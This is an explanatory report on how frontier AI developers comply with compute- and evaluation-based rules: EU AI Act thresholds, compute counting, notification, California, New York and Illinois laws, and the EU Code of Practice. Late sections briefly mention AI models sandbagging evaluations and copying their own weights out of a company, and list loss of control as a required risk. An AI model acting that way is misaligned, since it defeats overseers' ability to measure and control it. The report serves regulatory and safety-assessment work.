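# How frontier AI developers comply with rules based on training compute and evaluation results

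## What triggers a duty and what a developer then owes

Frontier AI regulation places legal duties on companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at these developers, and China and South Korea have rules that partly overlap with those laws. Lawmakers in the EU and the three states were concerned about severe, large-scale harm. According to a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, the state laws concern events that kill or injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Such events could result from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, from attacks or serious crimes that a model carries out by itself, or from a model's escape from human control. EU law sets no such figures and also covers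 harmful manipulation.

Few models could contribute to harm on that scale, so each law needs a trigger, meaning a fact that brings a developer or a model under a duty. The trigger may be the amount of computation used in training, a test result, or the developer's revenue. It determines whom the law covers, which is a separate question from what those developers must then do. People who argue about these laws often confuse the two. For example, someone who thinks computation is a poor measure of danger is objecting to the trigger, and may have no objection to a duty to report accidents.

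### Training compute

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them step by step as the model processes data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. Here, FLOP always refers to a count of operations, not operations per second.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip common in AI data centres, which can perform 312 trillion operations (FLOP) a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. The EU's compute threshold, above which its heaviest model duties are presumed to apply, is 10^25 FLOP. Reaching that in ten weeks would take about 5,300 of these chips, and reaching the US states' figure of 10^26 in the same time would take ten times as many. Real training runs need more chips, because chips rarely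 work at full speed.

Lawmakers chose training compute as a trigger for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it before training starts, from the model's design and the amount of data, and has good reason to do so carefully because it must book and pay for the chips. A regulator can therefore impose duties that apply during training, such as protecting the weights against theft. The company that rents out the chips can also check the figure without seeing how the model works.

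Compute is also expensive. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a final training run at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. These figures exclude staff and earlier experiments, and assume a rather low rental price for chips. A high threshold therefore spares universities and most small firms. This protection weakens over time, because the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled about every 2.1 years.

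The third and most disputed reason is that compute has tracked ability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of its prediction error. Models with lower loss have tended to perform better on useful tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if misused. But each of these relationships is loose. Some abilities improve in jumps, a few have got worse with scale, and the harm a model does depends heavily on who uses it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds but still call compute a very crude proxy for risk. They want to use it as an initial filter to pick out models for closer study, and would base the choice of safeguards mostly on the results of that study.

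### Evaluations and capability thresholds

The closer study consists mostly of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards prevent.

Elicitation is the attempt to bring out a model's full ability by prompting, tools or further training. Suppose a developer is testing whether a new model could help an amateur break into company networks. The staff build 40 practice networks, each with a known weakness. Given one plain instruction to attack them, the model gets into 4. The staff then use a version not trained to refuse such requests, and give it a command line, better instructions and several tries at each network. With this elicitation, it gets into 22.

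A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must apply stronger safeguards. A test score says little about whether a model has reached that level unless one knows how hard the testers tried to bring out its ability. If this developer set its threshold at success on half the practice networks, the model has crossed it. But if the staff had stopped testing after the plain instruction, they would have concluded in good faith that the model was far below the threshold.

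Developers can't run evaluations until there is a model to test. They can test an unfinished version, but further training may change the result, and scaling laws predict loss far better than they predict a particular skill such as breaking into networks. For this reason, Heim and Koessler rule out evaluations as an early filter, although they prefer them for deciding on safeguards. A law triggered only by capabilities would leave the training run unregulated, including the weeks when someone might steal the weights.

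One proposal is to use compute thresholds and evaluations in sequence. Passing a compute threshold would oblige the developer to evaluate the model, and the results would help determine which safeguards it needs. Precautions from the training period could lapse if the evaluations showed they were unnecessary. The EU's Digital Services Act already works this way for online platforms. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the risks it creates, although reaching that number does not in itself make it dangerous.

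### Whom the laws cover

The EU places its heaviest model duties on providers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model is in this category if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, can exempt a model above this threshold or include one below it.

California, New York and Illinois set a threshold ten times higher. Their laws cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year.

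The number of models above these thresholds is uncertain. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 and no known model above 10^26. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that by May 2026 three models had passed 10^26 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen lay between the two thresholds. Both relied on estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The total hardly changed in seventeen months of heavy investment, probably more because developers disclose little than because they trained few models. This is one reason a law cannot rest on outside estimates.

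### What a covered developer owes

Duties vary less from one set of rules to another than triggers do. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and found four measures in all of them: a written safety framework, its publication, an assessment of risks, and steps to reduce those risks. Under the laws enacted so far, a developer has six duties.

A provider whose model meets the EU threshold must notify the Commission. According to METR, from 2027 Illinois will also require a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement before it runs a frontier model there, and to renew the filing every year.

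The developer must assess the model for the risks the law names. In the EU, this includes evaluating the model. In the three states, the developer follows its own frontier framework, a written plan for assessing and limiting severe risks.

How much a developer must publish depends on the jurisdiction. The state laws require it to publish its framework and, with each new frontier model, a transparency report that summarises the risk assessments and their results. Developers often use the system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, as this report. In the EU, companies that have signed the Code of Practice, a detailed guide to complying with the AI Act, send the AI Office a confidential Model Report on each model's risks and safeguards. They publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

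A developer must report incidents. California allows 15 days for most reportable incidents, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three shorten the limit to 24 hours when there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU Code sets deadlines from 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm.

A developer may have to undergo an audit. Of the three states, only Illinois requires one, by an independent firm every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, but does not judge whether the models are safe.

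Lastly, the developer must keep records. In Illinois, for example, it must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward. Protections for model weights and for employees who raise concerns also recur across the laws, usually alongside these six duties.

### Where the American numbers came from

The threshold of 10^26 operations entered American policy through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Under section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023), the Secretary of Commerce was to require companies developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models" to tell the federal government about their training plans, their protection of model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers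 deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Until the Secretary issued a more precise technical definition, the duty would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the reporting threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report if the machines were in one data centre, were connected by network links of over 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

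President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (The White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). Judging by Pistillo and Villalobos's evidence, no known model had yet crossed the order's main threshold. The order had left unclear whether fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, counted towards a model's total training compute.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have imposed much heavier duties at the same compute threshold. It covered a model whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. An existing covered model counted as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. A copy with less fine-tuning counted as a derivative, and the original developer's safety plan had to address the risks of derivatives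 too.

The cost condition would have exempted models just over the compute line, because $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations at Heim and Koessler's prices. As chips became cheaper, it would have exempted larger and larger models.

Before training began, SB 1047 would have required a covered developer to have a safety plan and the means to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have forbidden release where there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required yearly audits from 2026, and obliged operators of computing clusters to check customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom 2024), he objected that a rule for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since small specialised models might be as dangerous.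 But he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) reported. The law keeps the compute threshold he had objected to, but replaces the training cost test with one based on the developer's revenue. It drops the shutdown duty, the compulsory audit and the rules for computing clusters. An analysis for the California Legislature records that amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Lawmakers put off regulating small models, but accepted in the findings of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

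New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 adopted the same trigger. No binding federal rule has replaced the 2023 order's reporting duty. According to CSIS, a June 2026 White House order created a voluntary scheme under which companies give the government access to models before release.

The table compares these laws with the rules in China and South Korea. China's rules apply based on the kind of service a company offers and have no compute threshold, while South Korea's combine a compute threshold with other conditions.

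| Rule | Trigger | Authority | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP, or designation | European Commission, through its AI Office | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; for most duties also revenue over $500 million | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General enforces | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
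| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Department of Financial Services receives incident reports | 1 January 2027 | Similar to California, according to METR |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Similar to California, according to METR; $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement |
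| China, interim measures on generative AI services | Offering a generative AI service to the public; extra duties if it can sway public opinion | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other ministries | 15 August 2023 | No sum of their own; other statutes set the fines |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act, safety duties | 10^26 FLOP together with further conditions | Ministry of Science and ICT | 22 January 2026 | 30 million won |

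## Counting, notifying and contesting under the EU's 10^25 threshold

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a tenth of the American and South Korean figure, so more developers have to work out whether their models exceed it. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, leaves this calculation to the provider. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based.

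### The presumption

Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission can specify tests for this, but had not done so by July 2025, when it issued guidelines on the subject. The Act therefore relies on a presumption that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP have these capabilities. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still gives that figure. The Commission must adjust it when technical progress makes this necessary.

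The presumption can be wrong in either direction, so the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page lets a provider contest it and lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

The Act does not explain how to count training compute, so providers use the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It may amend or withdraw them as technology and experience change. The Article 51 page still linked to them after the amendments of July 2026.

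Before considering the 10^25 threshold, a developer has to determine whether its model is general-purpose. The Commission's rough test is whether the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, the draft had suggested 10^22. The Commission raised the figure because its examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profit groups, which it did not want to cover. The test has exceptions. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech exceeds the compute figure but is not general-purpose.

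### What counts towards the total

The 10^25 threshold applies to cumulative training compute. *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, defines this as the computation used in all activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment. Its examples are pre-training (the long first stage, in which the model learns from a very large body of data), generating synthetic data (using a model to produce training material) and fine-tuning.

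In its guidelines, the Commission turns this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes any computation that directly changes the model's parameters. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision, so switching to less precise numbers to make chips run faster does not reduce the count.

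The compute used to generate synthetic data counts if the public has no access to the data, and this includes compute for samples the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it could not have picked the 10 without the rest. A developer that merges existing models or starts from existing weights adds the compute used to produce those weights.

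The Commission's annex on counting does not mention reinforcement learning by name. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. The computation spent updating the model's parameters clearly counts. The computation spent producing the attempts very probably counts too, because the attempts contribute to the model's capabilities in much the same way as synthetic data. This matters for developers that use a large share of their chips for reinforcement learning, since producing the attempts can take more computation than learning from them.

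Providers can leave out:

- evaluations, red-teaming and other purely diagnostic work
- exploratory research and failed experiments, where the only benefit is what the staff learned
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward model that scores attempts in reinforcement learning
- the training of a parent model used for distillation
- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible
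- calculations that the chips repeat in order to save memory.

Because the count excludes parent models, some very capable models could fall below the threshold. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Suppose training takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP for the large model and 2 × 10^24 for the small one. The small model may gain much of the large one's ability, yet its provider counts only the 2 × 10^24, plus the compute used to generate any private training data with the large model. If such a model proved dangerous, the Commission would have to designate it individually.

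### Two ways to estimate it

Providers may use any sound method. The Commission describes two, one based on the model's architecture and one based on the hardware.

The architecture method counts the operations that the training calculation itself requires. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many. This gives six operations per parameter per token:

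training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. The amount of data matters as much as the size of the model. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer used 36 trillion tokens. A model six times larger took only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, on 3.3 trillion tokens.

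The formula is an approximation for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. It leaves out some operations that grow with the length of the text a model reads at once, so it can underestimate the compute used to train on very long documents.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design instead of a dense one. They contain many groups of parameters, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for any one token. It was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold, when N is the 37 billion active parameters. Counting all 671 billion would give 6.0 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

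For mixture-of-experts models, the active parameters are the right ones to use, although the Commission does not discuss these models. Its short formula uses the total number of parameters, but only for dense models. Its general formula multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass, and parameters that a token never reaches add no operations. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) discuss complex architectures as one of the difficulties in estimating compute and see a need for standardised methods.

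The hardware method starts from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform each second in theory, and utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. If a developer runs 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second each, at an average utilisation of 40%, the total after 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) is about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer would pass the EU threshold midway through the fifteenth day.

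Utilisation is usually the least certain of these figures. If it were 30% instead of 40%, the total would fall to 4.7 × 10^25. Engineers also measure it in different ways, and some measures include the repeated calculations that the Commission lets providers leave out. If a developer repeats the whole prediction step to save memory, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, so an uncorrected hardware figure is a third too high.

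The methods suit different stages of training. A developer knows how many tokens it used in pre-training, which makes the architecture method easy to use. In reinforcement learning, where the model may make thousands of attempts of very different lengths, it is often simpler to look up how long the chips ran.

### Why an estimate of 8 × 10^24 leaves a developer unsure

A provider must judge, as best it can, that its estimate is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. It must also document its method, its assumptions and how uncertain they are.

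With an estimate of 8 × 10^24, the permitted error is 2.4 × 10^24 in either direction, so the true total could be from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold at the top of the range. The same is true of every estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25. If the estimate is just above 10^25, the true figure may be below the threshold. However, the margin does not move the threshold, so a provider whose estimate is 1.1 × 10^25 cannot skip notification because the true figure might be 9 × 10^24.

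An estimate of this size may also cover only pre-training. For example, a developer might plan to train a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 13.3 trillion tokens. It might also plan to use an existing model of the same size to generate 10 trillion tokens of private synthetic data, and expect to keep 2 trillion of them. Generating tokens requires only the prediction step, so it takes two operations per parameter per token. After pre-training, the developer would use 2,000 chips for 35 days of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

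| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 100 billion parameters × 13.3 trillion tokens | 8.0 × 10^24 |
| Synthetic data | 2 × 100 billion parameters × 10 trillion tokens | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2,000 chips × 35 days × 10^15 FLOP per second × 20% utilisation | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Evaluations and failed experiments | Not counted | 0 |
| Total | | 1.1 × 10^25 |

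The full plan takes the model over the threshold only because the developer must count discarded samples. If it counted only the 2 trillion tokens it kept, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24.

### Forecasting a crossing and notifying the Commission

A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will. Providers usually know before the model meets the threshold, because they have to book chips in advance.

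The Commission expects providers to estimate a model's cumulative training compute before the main pre-training run begins. They can base the estimate on the planned number of parameters and training tokens, or on the chips and days they have booked. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two-week notification period begins. Otherwise, the provider must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute use.

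Because the developer in the example had planned everything in advance, it would have to notify before training started. Without the synthetic data, its forecast would have been 9.2 × 10^24, and it would not have had to notify at that point. If it then decided halfway through training to add the data, the two-week notification period would start when it knew that the new total would exceed the threshold.

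Providers continue to monitor compute after release because the Commission treats everything they do to a model, from the start of the large pre-training run onward, as part of the same model's life. A series of updates could therefore push a model over the threshold a year after customers began using it. In the preamble, however, cumulative compute covers work done "prior to deployment", and a provider could cite those words to dispute the Commission's view.

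It is also unclear how sure a provider must be before a crossing counts as known. The Commission's test is whether the provider can "reasonably foresee" that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. Erben and colleagues ask for more clarity and examine a proposal to require notification when a developer commits resources to pre-training. That commitment would be easier to prove afterwards than what a company's engineers believed in a particular week, because a signed contract for chips has a date.

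The notification can be short. The provider reports the compute to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describes how it arrived at the number, including any approximations. It sends this to the AI Office, which has practical guidance on notifying, according to the European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which accompanies the full document.

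These rules have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission expected companies that were already training or planning a model above the threshold to notify it within two weeks of that date. Providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. This later deadline applies to Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the company. The provider's duties then apply retroactively from when the model met the condition.

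### Modifying another company's model

Many companies take a model that someone else has trained and train it further. The Commission regards such a company as the provider of a new model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set a similar threshold, but as a fixed number of operations.

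The Commission prefers a fraction because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. Training on another trillion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B and 2.2 × 10^23 for DeepSeek-V3, but these amounts are 6% and 7% of the models' original pre-training compute. For ordinary further training, the number of parameters cancels out, so a company meets the test if it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For Llama 3.1 405B this would be 5.2 trillion tokens, or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Few companies fine-tune on anything near that scale. The Commission says that few modifications may currently meet the test, and that it wrote the rule mainly for the future.

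If a company cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, it uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) when that model has systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, the threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP.

The fallback is usually stricter than the main rule. For someone modifying Llama 3.1 405B, it would allow about a quarter of the compute that the limit based on the model's actual training compute allows. Meta has published the model's parameter and token counts, so anyone can calculate the actual figure and doesn't need the fallback. The fallback is more likely to matter for models whose developers publish neither count, but customers often fine-tune those models through the developer's own service and never hold the weights. The Commission has noted that control over the weights may be important in deciding who has modified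 the model.

A company that modifies a model without systemic risk past the one-third threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the company passes the threshold with a model that has systemic risk, the law presumes that the new version has systemic risk too. The company must then notify the Commission and take on all the duties of a provider of a model with systemic risk.

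The one-third test leaves a gap just below the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and another trains it further with 2 × 10^24. A single company that did all this training would have to notify, because the total is 1.05 × 10^25. But the second company used less than a third of the original compute, and the first company's own total is below 10^25, so neither has to notify based on compute alone. The Commission could still designate the model or, because the one-third test is only indicative, show that the second company changed it significantly.

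### What a rebuttal needs

A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. The provider must supply the evidence, and the Commission will assess whether that evidence manifestly calls the presumption into question.

The most direct argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. To support it, the provider should submit benchmark results, or forecast results if training is not finished. The Commission also strongly advises providers to include anything else that affects what the model can do: its architecture and number of parameters, the amount of data and how the developer selected it, the training techniques, the kinds of input and output, the tools the model is likely to use, and the length of text it can handle.

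The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so the standard rises as the field advances. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25. A provider that notifies the Commission of a 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP model in late 2026, when a few models have passed 10^26, has a better case than it would have had two years earlier. This partly compensates for the fixed threshold, although each provider has to make the argument for itself.

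A provider has to present its arguments with the notification, so one that notifies before training has no test results to support them. It can only extrapolate from smaller models, which predicts particular skills poorly. Article 52 has no express procedure for submitting new arguments after a rejection, once the finished model has been tested. The right to request a reassessment belongs to providers whose models the Commission has designated.

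In principle, a provider could concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risk. The Commission gives no example of such an argument that would succeed, and it rules out the claim that safeguards have made the model safe. In its view, a model with good safeguards still poses risks that someone must keep assessing. The provider still has a later duty to reduce those risks, and it can use the safeguards to fulfil that duty.

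Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. The provider must fulfil its duties in the meantime. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a rejection confirms that the duties applied from the moment the model met the threshold, while an acceptance ends them when the provider hears of it. A provider whose arguments succeed must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, or if the information it gave proves misleading or seriously incomplete. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

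### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can designate models that are as capable or influential as the most advanced ones but took less compute to train. This power might matter for models like DeepSeek-V3, whose pre-training used only a third of 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 would come under the heavier duties only if later training more than tripled the total or the Commission designated it.

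The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the scientific panel that advises it. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the panel has 60 independent experts and had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began in August 2026.

The criteria are in an annex to the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the compute used, and the kinds of input and output. Compute can also be indicated by estimated cost, training time or energy consumption, which may help where a developer has disclosed little. Recital 111 adds the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The European Commission says in its FAQ on the Act that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The Commission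 could therefore designate a model that runs long tasks on its own, even if its developer used little compute to train it.

A designated provider's duties begin when it learns of the decision. It can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

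### The public record so far

The Commission has been able to make all these decisions since 2 August 2025, and it must publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk. As of early October 2026, there appears to be no published list and no public report of a specific notification, designation or rebuttal.

Some companies may nevertheless have notified the Commission. It must protect trade secrets when it publishes the list, and a developer may not want rivals to know how much compute it used. The Commission also appears to treat some models as belonging to the category already. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. One group of requests covered security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, which fall mainly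 under the rules for models with systemic risk. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president responsible for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

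## Evaluations and Model Reports under the EU Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act gives the provider of a model with systemic risk four duties. The provider must evaluate the model, partly by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce the systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office; and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. The text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page reproduces, does not specify how long an evaluation should take, who should carry it out, or how much risk is acceptable.

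Companies can find more detailed answers in the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the EU published on 10 July 2025. The independent experts Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, which divides the work into ten commitments and sets deadlines for many of them. The Code's other two chapters cover transparency and copyright and apply to general-purpose models of every size.

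### One model from notification to release

Suppose a company that has signed the Code notifies the Commission on Monday 7 June 2027 that a language model it is about to train will exceed 10^25 FLOP. The company plans to release the model in the EU on 4 October. Its main deadlines would be as follows.

| Step | Deadline in the Code | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the frontier framework | Four weeks after notification, and at least two weeks before release | 5 July 2027 |
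| Give the AI Office the framework | Five business days after approval | 12 July 2027 at the latest |
| Complete the full risk assessment | Before release | 4 October 2027 |
| Give the AI Office the Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later under certain conditions | 4 October 2027, or 25 October |
| Update the Model Report | At least every six months for the company's most capable models | 4 April 2028 |
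| Review the framework | At least every 12 months after release | 4 October 2028 |
| Keep technical documentation | At least 10 years after release | 4 October 2037 |

The company begins with its frontier framework, which the Code calls a Safety and Security Framework. The framework describes how the company will assess and reduce risks, which levels of dangerous ability would require stronger safeguards, and what those safeguards would be. It also estimates when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of its models has reached. A developer that has never written such a document can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which takes most of its content from the Code.

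The framework must also describe who is responsible for what. The Code distinguishes between overseeing risk management, managing the risks, monitoring that work, and checking that the arrangement is adequate. A company can choose its own structure, but the Code presumes that it has met this requirement if it follows a set model. In that model, the executive who monitors risk management must not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a checklist because this part of the commitment on responsibility most needed clarification.

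During training, the company runs quick automated tests at points it chose in advance, such as each time training compute doubles. These tests need not meet the Code's full standard for evaluations. If a result is worrying, the company broadens the assessment or starts the full process early.

The full process starts with a list of risks, four of which are compulsory:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
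- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated attacks on computer systems
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

The company must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, such as threats to privacy or the economy. Such a risk is systemic only if it comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models, would significantly affect the EU market, and could spread at scale.

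For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how harm could occur. A cyber scenario might describe a small criminal group with little expertise using the model to break into hospital networks. The company then gathers evidence from research, past incidents and evaluations of the model. It works out the steps that lead from the model's abilities to the harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate".

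### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Under the Code, each company sets its own levels of risk, called systemic risk tiers, rather than having to meet a pass mark set by the Code. These tiers work as capability thresholds. Each must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. A company whose model reaches its highest tier must therefore define a new one.

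In the earlier example, the cyber tier is set at half of the 40 practice networks. Once a model reaches it, the company must apply the safeguards that its framework prescribes for that tier.

The company also needs a safety margin, because its tests may have missed some of the model's ability, the model may improve after the assessment, and attackers may get past the safeguards. A result of 18 out of 40 would be below the tier, but the company could hardly consider that margin safe if its staff believed better tools would add a few more successes.

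If the company finds the risks unacceptable, or can foresee that they soon will be, it must take steps to make them acceptable before proceeding. It can withhold the model, restrict who may use it, or add safeguards and then repeat the assessment. The rule covers developing and using a model as well as releasing it, so it applies even if only the company's own staff use the model.

Safeguards may include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and initially giving access only to vetted customers. They must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can train the refusals away, so the company needs either safeguards that still work after such training or evidence that the model is acceptable without them.

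The company must also protect the model's weights against theft. It sets a security goal that names the attackers it is guarding against, which must include insiders and groups of about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. Insiders include employees and AI models that might copy their own weights out of the company. The suggested measures include a register of every device that stores the weights, strong encryption, and a check at least every six months on who has access. A company can replace a suggested measure with another that achieves the same purpose. It is exempt from the whole commitment if its model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little.

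The company writes its own risk tiers, so it could follow every step and still accept more risk than a cautious regulator would. How well the Code limits risk therefore depends heavily on how the company justifies its tiers and on whether the AI Office can judge that justification.

### What makes an evaluation adequate

Under the Code, model evaluations must measure what they are meant to measure, fairly indicate how the model would behave outside the laboratory, and produce the same results when repeated. Some testing must be open-ended, so that staff can discover dangerous behaviour they didn't think to look for.

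The company must elicit the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in its scenarios could. For the criminal group above, testers would have to give the model whatever tools, time and further training such a group could obtain. The tests must also match the way customers will use the model. If the company plans to sell a coding agent that can run programs for hours, a test with a short chat window would miss much of what the model can do. Testers must reduce the chance of sandbagging, in which a model detects that it is being tested and deliberately performs badly.

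Evaluators need both technical skill and knowledge of the particular risk. The Code suggests they can show this with a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, by having written an established test, or with three years' work in the field. Evaluators also need enough computing power to run long tests and repeat them, and engineers to fix faults that would lower the scores. For most risks and methods, at least 20 business days is an appropriate time to design, run and analyse the tests.

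Evaluators often need more than ordinary customer access. Where appropriate, they should receive a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), and technical data such as its internal activations. Otherwise they could mistake a model's refusal to do a task for an inability to do it. The company must balance this access against the security of the model's weights, and the Code does not specify how much access is enough in a given case.

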